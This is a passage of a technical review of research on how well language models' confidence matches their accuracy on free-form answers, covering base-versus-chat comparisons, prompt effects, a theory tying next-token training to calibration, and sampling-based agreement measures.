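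The Brier scores fit this explanation. With a temperature fitted to known answers, the chat model's own probabilities had a Brier score of 0.170 on TriviaQA, about the same as the base model's 0.172. On Natural Questions, the base model's Brier score was 0.235, but under the same assumption, subtracting 0.246 from all its confidences would lower it to 0.174, the same as the chat model's after temperature scaling. On these two tests, the base model seems to have been less confident than the chat model but not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It did seem better at separating them on MMLU, where its Brier score was 0.147 and the chat model's was 0.202 even after temperature scaling.

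The arithmetic mean may have contributed to the overconfidence on hard questions. As the Bach example shows, a wrong name can score 0.65 despite a very unlikely first token if the remaining tokens are predictable. Many such answers in a dataset would make almost any model look overconfident. Tan and colleagues chose this mean to reduce the effect of answer length, and their results do not show how much the choice matters.

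These results also don't show how well base models are calibrated when they write their own answers. Here the base model scored answers that another model wrote, so its confidence was low for any answer it would have been unlikely to write itself. A base model writing its own answers would normally choose tokens to which it gives high probabilities, so its scores would tend to be higher, but its accuracy might not rise enough to match.

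Each further stage of training made the chat model's own scores less well calibrated. For Olmo 2 on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.163 after supervised training, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Larger models were better calibrated with either scorer. From the 7B to the 72B version of Qwen2.5, the ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.341 to 0.209 with the chat model's own scores and from 0.112 to 0.044 with the base model's.

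To avoid running the base model on every answer, Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the chat model's final internal state to the base model's, then applied the base model's output step to the result. Over all fifteen cases, average ECE was 0.370 for the chat model's own scores, 0.186 with the map and 0.164 with the base model itself. A chat model's internal state therefore still contains most of the information needed to reproduce its base model's confidence.

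### The same answer after different prompts

BaseCal changes which model scores an answer, whereas Kim and Kang changed only the text before the answer. They tested five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, without providing answer options, for a total of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

The original prompt came from Tian and colleagues and asked for a best guess and a probability. The token score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations.

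| Confidence | Mean | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.702 | 0.433 |

The average ECE of the token scores hardly changed, even though the mean score rose nearly fivefold. Average confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, but above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. Two studies of the same answers could therefore report the same ECE, with one finding the models underconfident and the other finding them overconfident.

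Which prompt gave better calibration depended on accuracy. The token scores were better calibrated after the original prompt in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, but in none of those with accuracy below 50%. This resembles the BaseCal results, in which scores that were about right for TriviaQA were much too high for harder questions.

Changing the prompt also sometimes changed whether token scores or stated confidence performed better. The method with the lower ECE switched in 8 of the 20 combinations, and in each case the difference was statistically clear under both prompts. The method with the higher AUROC also switched clearly in 8. On average, stated confidence had a higher ECE than token scores under both prompts, so the advantage over sampling that Tian and colleagues found for stated confidence in larger models does not extend to this comparison.

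Most of the effect came from telling the model how to answer. With "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn, adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised the mean score from 0.185 to 0.562 and the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Also asking for a probability made little difference to the ranking. The instruction plausibly helps because chat models often answer in full sentences without it, so a name on its own gets a low probability whether or not it is right. He et al. had isolated a similar format factor for lettered multiple-choice questions. Here the factor must vary between questions, because multiplying every score by the same number would not have changed the AUROC.

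An answer also gets a higher score after the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang collected a second answer to each question by asking for a short guess. The two answers had almost the same average score after the bare question, but the first answer scored 0.187 higher than the second after the prompt that had produced the first. A model usually writes the answer to which it assigns the highest probability in that context, so its own answers tend to score higher there.

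Stated confidence also depends on wording. When Kim and Kang gave models correct TriviaQA answers and asked how likely each answer was to be correct, the models stated 0.114 more confidence in the dataset's main spelling than in another accepted spelling.

#### Base models and lettered questions

The prompt mattered less for the base versions of the five models than for the chat versions. When Kim and Kang changed the prompt, the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token scores moved by an average of 0.140 in the base models and 0.287 in the chat models. The AUROC of the token scores rose after the original prompt in 9 of 20 combinations for the base models and in all 20 for the chat models.

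This is suggestive, but the base models often did not follow the requested format, and Kim and Kang had to discard those replies. They kept 93% and 97% of the replies from the two Qwen models, 37% from Mistral 7B, 16% from Llama 3 8B and 12% from Ministral 3 8B. The remaining questions may be ones where the models followed the prompt unusually well. Three of the base models also had no chat template, so the prompt change was slightly different for them.

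Much of the apparent stability of lettered answers may come from a clear instruction, which written answers can have as well. When the chat models answered SciQ and MMLU with letters, changing the prompt moved the difference in ECE by only 0.071 on average, and by 0.027 without Qwen3.5 9B. But even the plainer prompt in this test told the models to reply with only a letter. The closest comparison for written answers is the change from the short-guess instruction to the original prompt, which moved the difference in ECE by 0.113. The corresponding figures for AUROC were 0.043 with letters and 0.050 with written answers.

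### What a free-form calibration figure can mean

A "free-form" ECE depends on which string the researcher scores, which model scores it, what text comes before it, how the token probabilities are combined and how strict the grading is. Published studies differ on these choices. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 papers that compared stated confidence with another measure. The prompt used for that other measure asked for confidence in six methods but not in the other nine. For four methods, the source paper did not fully specify the prompt or where the answer began.

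Some free-form figures measure how well a model judges an answer after writing it, rather than using the probability of the answer itself. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 Chat 7B write an answer, then asked it whether the answer was correct and measured its confidence in replying "Yes" or "No". The average ECE was 0.127 on six sets of free-form questions, compared with 0.260 for option probabilities on MMLU. The lower figure does not show that the model is better calibrated on written answers than on letters, because the two figures measure different kinds of confidence. The standard of correctness also differs, since Shen and colleagues counted a written answer as correct if its text was similar enough to the reference answer, while MMLU requires the right letter.

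Even when a study scores the answer's tokens, its result should be interpreted narrowly. The ECE of 0.173 for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA means that the average probability per token, after a prompt with five short answers, differed from accuracy by about 17 percentage points. It does not mean that the model overestimated its chance of being right by that much.

Such scores can still be useful for deciding which answers to check, especially if their AUROC is high, but the threshold has to be set using the same prompt and similar questions. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction to the token scores under one prompt and applied it under the other, the Brier score was 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with a correction fitted to that second prompt. Tan and colleagues found a similar problem when the questions changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, a temperature fitted to one dataset gave an ECE about 0.09 higher on the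 other datasets than on its own.

Comparing a base model with its chat version is most informative when both score the same answers after the same text, as in BaseCal. Even then, a low score can reflect either uncertainty about the answer or a higher probability for a different wording of it.

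## The theory of when next-token training calibrates whole answers

Adding up the probabilities of every wording of an answer removes that ambiguity, but it isn't obvious that the totals should be calibrated, because pre-training scores a model one token at a time and never groups "Canberra" with "It's Canberra". Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why the totals are often calibrated anyway, and when they need not be, in a November 2025 preprint that later appeared at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference.

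The theory starts from the fact that training a model on tokens also trains it on whole replies. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. When "Johann", "Sebastian" and "Bach" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.95 and 0.99, their losses are 1.20, 0.05 and 0.01. The total, about 1.27, is also the negative logarithm of the string probability, 0.28. A model therefore lowers its loss by giving more probability to the complete replies that occur in its training text.

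### Classes of replies

Nakkiran and colleagues use a function, B, that sorts every possible reply to a question into a class. One class might contain all replies that mean "Paris". The probability of a class is the total probability of the replies in it, and the model's confidence is the probability of its largest class:

confidence = max over classes k of Σ P(reply | question), summed over the replies in class k

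The model is calibrated on these classes if, among the questions where its confidence is 70%, the reference answer falls in the largest class 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues call this B-confidence-calibration.

B can sort by something other than meaning. The table shows three versions of B applied to the question about Australia's capital, with the same probabilities as before.

| How B sorts replies | Largest class | Confidence | What calibration requires at this confidence |
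|---|---|---|---|
| By option letter | "B" | 0.70 | The chosen letter is right 70% of the time |
| By exact wording | "Canberra" | 0.38 | The reference answer has exactly the chosen wording 38% of the time |
| By meaning | All replies meaning Canberra | 0.70 | The reference answer has the chosen meaning 70% of the time |

When a model answers with an option letter, one token determines the answer's class, so the class probability equals the option probability. A model can be calibrated on both exact wordings and meanings, but its probabilities for exact wordings look underconfident when researchers grade them by meaning.

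### Calibration and the training loss

The central theorem is that a model is calibrated on its classes exactly when no adjustment based only on its class confidence would lower its average loss. An adjustment is a rule such as "whenever the largest class has 70% probability, multiply the probability of every reply in it by 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one". The rule can vary with confidence, but it can't use any other information about the question.

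Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. The rule above lowers its confidence on those questions to 60%, because 0.70 × 0.643 = 0.45, and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60.

| Reference answer | Share of questions | Loss at 70% confidence | Loss at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the largest class | 60% | 0.357 | 0.511 |
| In any other class | 40% | 1.204 | 0.916 |
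| Weighted average | | 0.696 | 0.673 |

The adjustment raises the loss on most questions but lowers it by more on the others, so the average loss falls by 0.023 per question. The table leaves out the part of the loss that depends on which reply occurs within each row. The adjustment doesn't change that part, because it multiplies the probabilities of all replies in the largest class by one factor and those of all other replies by another.

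The theorem relies on cross-entropy being a proper loss, which means that the best forecast for an event that happens 60% of the time is 60%. If a model is miscalibrated at some level of confidence, moving its confidence at that level towards its accuracy therefore lowers the loss, while changing a calibrated model's confidence raises it. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) established this connection for predictors of yes/no outcomes, and Nakkiran and colleagues extended it to language models and to any choice of classes.

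The theorem can apply even to a model that answers few questions correctly. Learning more answers could greatly lower the model's loss, but the theorem only concerns reductions that come from adjusting its confidence.

The theorem also has an approximate version for real models, which are never perfectly calibrated. With cross-entropy, if the best adjustment would reduce the loss by s per question, the ECE is at most √(s/2). In the example, that gives an upper limit of 0.106, close to the actual error of 0.10. However, adjusting a model that is 70% confident and 69% right could reduce the loss by only about 0.0002 per question, roughly a hundredth as much as in the example, so training puts very little pressure on the model to remove small errors.

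### Whether pre-training finds the adjustment

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the theorem without assuming anything about how a model was trained. To conclude that base models are calibrated, they have to assume that pre-training has already made every easily learned improvement. In their informal statement, any adjustment the model could learn with a little fine-tuning would no longer lower its loss.

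This is plausible and much weaker than assuming that the model has reached the lowest possible loss. Błasiok and colleagues point out that a few extra layers of a neural network could carry out a simple adjustment, so a developer could get the resulting reduction in loss by adding layers and training further. A state-of-the-art model probably has few such easy improvements left. They also prove that an idealised kind of training produces calibrated predictors. It finds the best trade-off between loss and a complexity penalty, within a family of models that can carry out the adjustments. Nobody has shown that training real networks is equivalent to this.

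Their counterexample shows why the model must be able to carry out the adjustment. Suppose outcomes 0 and 1 are equally common, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1 for outcome 0 and from −1 to 3 for outcome 1. Between −1 and 1, the true probability of outcome 1 is always one half. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its probabilities are too low on the left of this range and too high on the right. Its best curve is badly calibrated, yet has a lower loss than a constant forecast of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated.

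The reduction in loss must also show up in the training loss. Calibration depends on the loss on new questions, but training lowers the loss on the training examples. These two losses stay close when a model trains about once on a huge body of text, but they can diverge when it trains repeatedly on a small dataset, as older image classifiers did. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while classifier developers often care only about the error rate and keep training. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that calibration worsened when they fine-tuned for several passes over the same small dataset.

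### Predicting the answer before writing it

Adjusting confidence is also harder for a language model than for an ordinary classifier. A classifier outputs its confidence directly, whereas a language model can lower its confidence in the answer "Canberra" only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first.

Suppose the 70% confidence in Canberra comes from the first tokens below. The third column gives the probability that a reply starting with that token will end up naming Canberra. To lower the total to 60%, the model must multiply each token's probability by

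1 + (0.643 − 1) × (probability of ending at Canberra)

and then rescale.

| First token | Old probability | Probability of ending at Canberra | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.38 | 1.0 | 0.643 | 0.326 |
| "It's" | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.238 |
| "The" | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.786 | 0.210 |
| "Sydney" | 0.17 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.227 |

"The" becomes slightly more likely because replies that start with it name Canberra less often than replies do overall, although most of them still name it. After "The", the model has to make a similar correction at each later token until the answer is settled.

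To do this, the model needs estimates of its overall confidence in Canberra, which determines the size of the correction, and of how likely each possible next token is to lead to that answer. It must therefore predict its distribution of answers before writing one, but it doesn't need to identify the correct answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model can easily compute these probabilities, a small circuit added to it can make the correction. This shows that the correction is easy to represent, but not that training would learn it. For practical use, they simplify the condition to say that a base model should be calibrated on a set of classes if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its replies will be distributed among them. They leave out the predictions the model would need partway through a reply because predicting from the question alone is probably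 the hardest case.

### Predictions for answer formats and training methods

On a lettered question, the model's first-token probabilities are already its distribution over classes, so it doesn't have to predict anything beyond that token. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be well calibrated, at least when the prompt resembles text they learned from. For short written answers, the model has to predict roughly what it will say, but not how it will phrase it. It can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of Australia, and a full-sentence answer should be about as well calibrated as a single word. The theory gives no direct reason for larger models to be better calibrated, although a very small model might predict its own answers poorly.

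A model that reasons through a hard maths problem before answering usually can't predict at the start what answer it will reach. To lower its confidence in the answer 42, it would have to make every line of reasoning that ends at 42 less likely from the first token, before it could recognise which ones those are. The argument for calibration therefore doesn't apply when the model needs reasoning to reach an answer it couldn't have given immediately. The theory doesn't predict whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident in this case.

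Supervised fine-tuning on example replies normally uses cross-entropy too, so the argument can still apply, but only to questions like those in the fine-tuning data. It does not imply that a model fine-tuned to spot duplicate questions will be calibrated on MMLU, which is what He and colleagues tested. It also holds only if the model has not overfitted its examples. The theory is therefore compatible with several earlier experiments in which supervised training harmed option probabilities, though it would not have predicted the size of the harm. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the loss of calibration to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, but in the 2026 conference version they attribute it to instruction tuning in general.

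**Preference and reward training.** The equivalence theorem still holds for a model trained on rewards. If the model is overconfident, lowering its confidence would reduce its cross-entropy, but its training no longer aims to reduce it. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, note that a reward for correctness alone does not depend on the model's confidence. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, but Nakkiran and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't rule calibration out. Some Mistral chat models stayed calibrated on letters, which is consistent with the theory. The theory doesn't cover what the rewards favour, so it can't explain why other chat models become overconfident.

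### A weaker form of calibration

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a similar argument for a different purpose. They want to show that a base model will produce plausible falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their lower bound on the share of false responses is

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid responses / number of errors) − δ

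The misclassification rate measures how badly the model's probabilities separate valid responses from random errors, and δ measures miscalibration. If possible errors far outnumber valid responses and δ is small, a model that can't tell true statements from false ones must often produce false ones.

To define δ, Kalai and colleagues take all the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is about 0.0027. Then

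δ = |share of the model's own responses above the threshold − share of training responses above it|

Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training should make δ small because a model could multiply the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by one number, then rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1. When that number is 1, the slope of the loss with respect to it has magnitude δ, so if δ is not zero, some small change to the number would lower the loss. The equivalence theorem uses the same reasoning, but with a separate adjustment for each level of confidence. They assume that the model is powerful enough to approximate the rescaling and don't examine how it would do so token by token.

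A small δ is much weaker evidence of calibration than a small ECE. Suppose a model favours one date for each question and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others. On half the questions, its favourite has a probability of 0.9 and is right 50% of the time. On the other half, its favourite has a probability of 0.5 and is right 90% of the time. Only the favourites are above the threshold. They make up 70% of the model's responses and 70% of the training responses, so δ is zero, but the ECE is 0.4. Kalai and colleagues note that δ is weaker than ECE, and that a model with no knowledge of language that gives every possible text the same probability also has a δ of zero. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls δ a weak form of calibration.

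Their argument also explains why a well-calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. A base model with no information about someone's birthday may give each date a probability of 1/365. It is then well calibrated, but any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had suggested that further training reduces such errors but worsens calibration. The *Nature* version likewise concludes that chat models which avoid falsehoods should be poorly calibrated.

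A high δ after chat training does not explain overconfidence, such as a chat model putting a probability of 0.99 on the wrong answer letter. It may instead reflect a sensible refusal to guess. Suppose 80% of training texts that mention certain people's birthdays give a date and 20% say it is unknown. A chat model that always replies "I don't know" has a δ of 0.8, because all of its responses but only 20% of the training responses are above the threshold. It is badly calibrated as a predictor of text without being overconfident about any birthday.

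### Questions the theory does not cover

Strictly, the argument by Nakkiran and colleagues applies only when the test questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Nobody pre-trains a model only on trivia questions, so they assume that a model trained on enough varied text behaves as if it had trained on each test. The model must also be able to tell subjects apart, which should be easy for most tests. Suppose a model that can't do this is 70% confident on both trivia and law, but gets 80% of the trivia and 60% of the law right. It is calibrated on an equal mixture of the two but off by 10 points on each, and training can't remove those errors.

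Nakkiran and colleagues would expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, because its questions invite popular misconceptions. If 80% of the texts that answer a question repeat a myth, a model that predicts text well will give the myth a probability of 0.80, even though it is wrong according to the answer key. The theory ties confidence to the answers in the training text, so confidence matches the truth only to the extent that the text does.

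The theory also predicts calibration only for the class the model considers most probable. If a model gives Canberra 0.70 and Sydney 0.17, the theory applies only to the 0.70. Calibrating the whole distribution would require a separate adjustment for every possible pattern of probabilities, too many for a model to learn from examples. An ECE that scores every option, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4, therefore tests more than the theory predicts. The theory doesn't cover averages of token probabilities, because they are not class probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues also don't address stated confidence.

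The theory's least precise term is "easy". Nakkiran and colleagues do not define mathematically which adjustments pre-training will learn, so a defender of the theory could explain away a miscalibrated base model by saying that the adjustment must have been hard. To reduce this problem, they propose a separate test of difficulty. A researcher samples a model's answers, trains a small add-on to predict their distribution from the question alone, and measures how far the predictions are from the actual distribution. The test does not require the correct answers, so a researcher can use it to predict calibration before anyone grades the model, as Nakkiran and colleagues did alongside their sampling experiments.

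## Sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory by sampling many replies to each question and measuring how often the replies agreed in meaning. They ran more than 650 evaluations, each with one model, one style of reply and one set of questions. The base and chat models came mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

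Two of the four question sets, GSM8K (word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), were mathematical. The other two, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, were factual, and SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. None of the four sets was multiple choice.

### From fifty replies to one confidence

Every prompt contained five solved examples that showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or reasoning followed by an answer. Only the maths prompts used the reasoning style. The researchers varied the structure of the example sentences so that a model would phrase the same answer in several ways, giving the grouping step different wordings to combine.

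The model answered up to 10,000 questions per set, 50 times each, at temperature 1, which means it drew each token with the probability it had computed. The researchers then reduced every reply to its core answer, using a simple text-matching program for short and reasoned replies and a chat model, Qwen3-14B, for sentence replies. They grouped maths answers that matched. For factual questions, Qwen3-14B also judged whether two answers agreed, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" would count as the same answer.

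Nakkiran and colleagues take the share of replies in the largest group as the confidence and mark that group's answer right or wrong. They measure calibration error with SmoothECE, which averages over neighbouring confidences instead of sorting them into bins. At the smoothing width they chose, 0.05, it behaves much like ordinary ECE.

### Answers in a word or a sentence

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four sets, whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Answer length made little difference, as the theory predicts. For base models with a few examples in the prompt, removing the options seems to do little harm to calibration when the score counts different wordings of the same answer together.

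Calibration also had no visible relation to accuracy, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were usually well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on lettered questions, but for written answers, Cole and colleagues had already found in 2023 that calibration stayed roughly constant as model size changed, while accuracy varied a great deal. A small model can be calibrated even if it answers few questions correctly, provided that its replies vary widely on the questions it tends to get wrong. If its most common answer to a hard question appears in 4 of 50 replies, its confidence is 8%, and it is calibrated if such answers are right 8% of the time.

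Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so an overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed one minus its accuracy, a limit that is lower for more accurate models. Apart from that limit, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relation between a chat model's accuracy and its calibration error.

Chat models may bunch their samples together for reasons unrelated to the evidence for an answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether models can draw at random from a distribution named in the prompt, calling each model 200 times per task at temperature 1. Instruction-tuned models could describe the distribution but failed to sample from it. As the researchers added larger fractions of the weight changes from instruction tuning to a base Qwen2.5 model, its behaviour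 moved steadily further from the original's.

### Reasoning before the answer

When base models reasoned first on maths problems, they became underconfident. The subject was not to blame, because the same models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered at once. (To keep the two conditions apart, the researchers had to discard some supposedly short replies, since certain models, especially Qwen's, reasoned even when the prompt asked for a single word.)

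A model that reasons before answering can appear underconfident when its wrong attempts scatter across many answers. Suppose a base model works through a word problem 50 times and 30 of its attempts reach the right answer, 42. The other 20 go wrong at different steps and end at a dozen different numbers. The right answer gets only 60% of the replies, but no wrong answer comes close. If most problems in the set look like this, the most common answer is right almost every time, while the average confidence is about 0.60. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K.

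A single reply in this example is right 60% of the time, so 0.60 would be a fair forecast for one reply but far too low for the answer that wins the vote. The underconfidence therefore comes partly from scoring the winning answer, which is right more often than a single reply.

Chat models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K too, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The theory doesn't predict either direction. A plausible explanation for the overconfidence is that attempts at harder problems more often contain the same mistake, so voting no longer removes it.

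Agreement among sampled answers can still be informative when it is higher or lower than accuracy. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares agreement with accuracy in 36 combinations of model and dataset and finds that the two rise together. It also warns that agreement is not itself a probability of being correct.

### Supervised and preference training compared

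To find out which part of chat training worsens calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models: the base model Mistral 7B, a version of it trained on example replies, and the same version after further preference training with DPO. With full-sentence answers, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

This result fits the theory, which gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO, and matches the jump in ECE that Luo and colleagues measured on lettered medical questions when Llama 3.1 8B went through DPO. But it comes from a single model lineage, and the supervised and preference training stages differ in data as well as loss. It is stronger evidence that preference training harms calibration than it is for the broader claim, in the 2026 version by Nakkiran and colleagues, that instruction-tuning procedures do so systematically.

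Training on rewards could in principle target calibration directly. Yu and colleagues combine a reward for correct answers with a second reward that depends on how much a model's sampled answers agree. They aim to make the samples agree consistently on right answers but not on wrong ones.

### Can a model predict its own answers?

According to the theory, a base model should be calibrated when it can easily predict its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five base Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three reply styles.

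They sampled 50 replies to each question and reduced them to core answers. Then they trained a small LoRA add-on to produce those answers immediately, with no sentence or reasoning around them. If a model reaches 42 in 60% of its reasoned replies and 48 in 10%, the add-on should learn to write "42" with probability 0.60 and "48" with probability 0.10. On 2,000 questions kept out of training, the researchers measured the remaining gap as

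gap = (average loss of the add-on on the model's answers) − (entropy of the model's answers)

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, and it is the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve. A gap of zero between the add-on's loss and the entropy therefore means the add-on has learned the distribution of answers perfectly.

Of the 15 combinations, those with small gaps were well calibrated. The combinations with large gaps and large calibration errors were the ones with reasoning, plus the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences.

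The reasoning cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Reasoning makes the answer hard to predict, but it also lets answers win the vote with weak pluralities, so both quantities could rise together without one explaining the other. The smallest model is more informative because it is an exception to the rule that size doesn't matter, and the self-prediction test identified it even though it wasn't reasoning. This result is encouraging for the theory, but it is only one case, on one dataset and in one model family.

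### A study that found less harm from instruction tuning

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, before and after instruction tuning, on 1,000 questions from each of five sets, including TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues had earlier reported that tuning raised ECE by 0.1 to 0.2, but Wang and Holmes found a much smaller rise on every set except TruthfulQA. They concluded that earlier work, which they describe as measuring token-level calibration, may have overestimated how much chat training harms calibration.

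Cole and colleagues had seen something similar in Flan-PaLM, whose calibration on ambiguous questions improved greatly when they measured confidence by agreement among samples instead of string probabilities. But Tian and colleagues used a different model, Llama 2 70B, as well as a different measure. Llama's developers may have tuned the later model in a way that harmed calibration less.

The disagreement with Nakkiran and colleagues needs a different explanation, since they also sampled replies, compared meanings and included Llama 3.1 70B and TriviaQA. But they looked at dozens of models and found chat models often overconfident, which leaves room for exceptions. The two studies also scored different things. Wang and Holmes picked one random reply, had GPT-4o mini rate how consistent it was with other samples, and used the average rating as the confidence in that reply, rather than taking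 a vote.

Three hypothetical models show how much this can matter. The first assigns a probability of 0.70 to its top answer and 0.30 to a runner-up, and the top answer is right on 70% of questions. The second is a chat version of the first that assigns 0.98 and 0.02 but is no more accurate. In both models, the runner-up is never right. The third reasons before answering, gives the right answer in 60% of its replies, and spreads the rest over 40 wrong answers.

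| Invented model | ECE, most common answer | ECE, one random reply |
|---|---|---|
| Base, answers at once | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Chat, answers at once | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Base, reasons first | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Scoring a random reply makes the base model look worse, because 30% of the time that reply is the runner-up, which has a confidence of 0.30 and is always wrong. It hardly affects the chat model, whose replies are nearly all the same. The apparent harm from chat training therefore falls from 0.28 to 0.18, though the models have not changed. The theory doesn't cover runners-up, so a base model can be exactly as calibrated as Nakkiran and colleagues predict and still have a sizeable error under Wang and Holmes's scoring.

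Their result for Gemma 2 27B is weak evidence that this happened. Its calibration often improved after instruction tuning, and its answers on TriviaQA and SciQ seemed better but about as varied as before. Better answers with the same level of agreement reduce calibration error only if the base model was overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues, who tested the same base model, found almost no miscalibration in base models that answered immediately. Differences in the prompts could also have contributed.

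Wang and Holmes also report that selective answering, in which a model answers only the questions it is more confident about, was about as good or better after instruction tuning. They measure it by average accuracy as the model declines more and more questions. A model that becomes more accurate will score higher on this measure even if its confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than before.

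Among chat models, agreement between replies generally had a lower calibration error than P(True) or stated confidence, with TruthfulQA again the exception. Wang and Holmes acknowledge that agreement had an advantage because it was the only measure based on the same consistency rating used to grade the answers. If GPT-4o mini rates too leniently, both the agreement between replies and their grades rise, so some of the error cancels out.

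### Asking the question in other words

Some of a chat model's overconfidence could come from the particular wording of a question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this in the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They sampled 12 answers to each question, using either one wording or several paraphrases, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They describe their results as calibration, but they report AUROCs, which do not measure overconfidence.

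| AUROC | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 answers to one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| 2 answers to each of 6 wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing barely helped the base model but closed about half of the chat model's deficit. A chat model that gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated may answer differently when the question is reworded, and those changes provide information that repeated sampling misses. The remaining deficit suggests that chat training lost some information about correctness, at least in this small, old model. However, each version judged its own answers, so their tasks differed somewhat.

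Cox and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in answers came from the wording of the question. With two paraphrases and six answers to each paraphrase, the estimate would be about 17% even for a model that ignored wording. It was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 26% and 32% on Natural Questions. Both models were therefore sensitive to wording, the chat model somewhat more so, but the difference between them nearly vanished with six paraphrases.

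### Grouping, examples, temperature and sample size

Measuring agreement between sampled answers avoids the problem of competing wordings only if the answers are grouped correctly. If the grouping model fails to merge "Canberra" with "Canberra, ACT", it splits the probability just as a string score would, and the model being tested looks underconfident. If it merges answers with different meanings, the tested model looks overconfident. Automatic grouping can also be inconsistent, matching A with B and B with C but not A with C.

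The measured uncertainty also depends on the rule for "same meaning". Wang and Holmes describe a model that always gives the same answer but supports it with different facts each time. Few of its replies would be strictly equivalent, so a strict rule would make the model appear very uncertain. Extracting the core answer first, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, prevents this. The grouping prompt in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also tells the model to ignore expressions of doubt, so "Maybe Canberra" counts as much as "Canberra".

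The five examples set the style and also help get a base model to answer the question. Without them, it may write something else, and the extraction prompt that Nakkiran and colleagues used leaves such replies unchanged, so they are unlikely to fall into any group. If 30% of replies don't answer the question and 70% of the rest say Canberra, the measured confidence in Canberra is 0.49. Nakkiran and colleagues used five examples in all their experiments, so their results don't show that base models are calibrated without any.

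Sampling temperature changes the probabilities of the answers. At temperature 0.5, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 for two single-token answers become 0.84 and 0.16, so a calibrated model becomes overconfident. Many studies sample at temperatures below 1. Cox and colleagues used 0.6 for Llama, and Tan and colleagues used 0.5 when they tested agreement as an alternative to their base-model scores. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of fixing a temperature by rule of thumb and instead adjust it to improve calibration (*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*). But raising the temperature can reduce accuracy. When Cox and colleagues varied it for GPT-3.5, better AUROCs came with lower accuracy, whereas paraphrasing improved the AUROC without that loss.

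Small samples exaggerate confidence, because the most common answer tends to be one that was drawn more often than its probability predicts. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that this answer's share of the samples is too high on average. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one's share will average 0.62 in 10 samples and 0.56 in 50. The bias nearly disappears when one answer is much more likely than the others.

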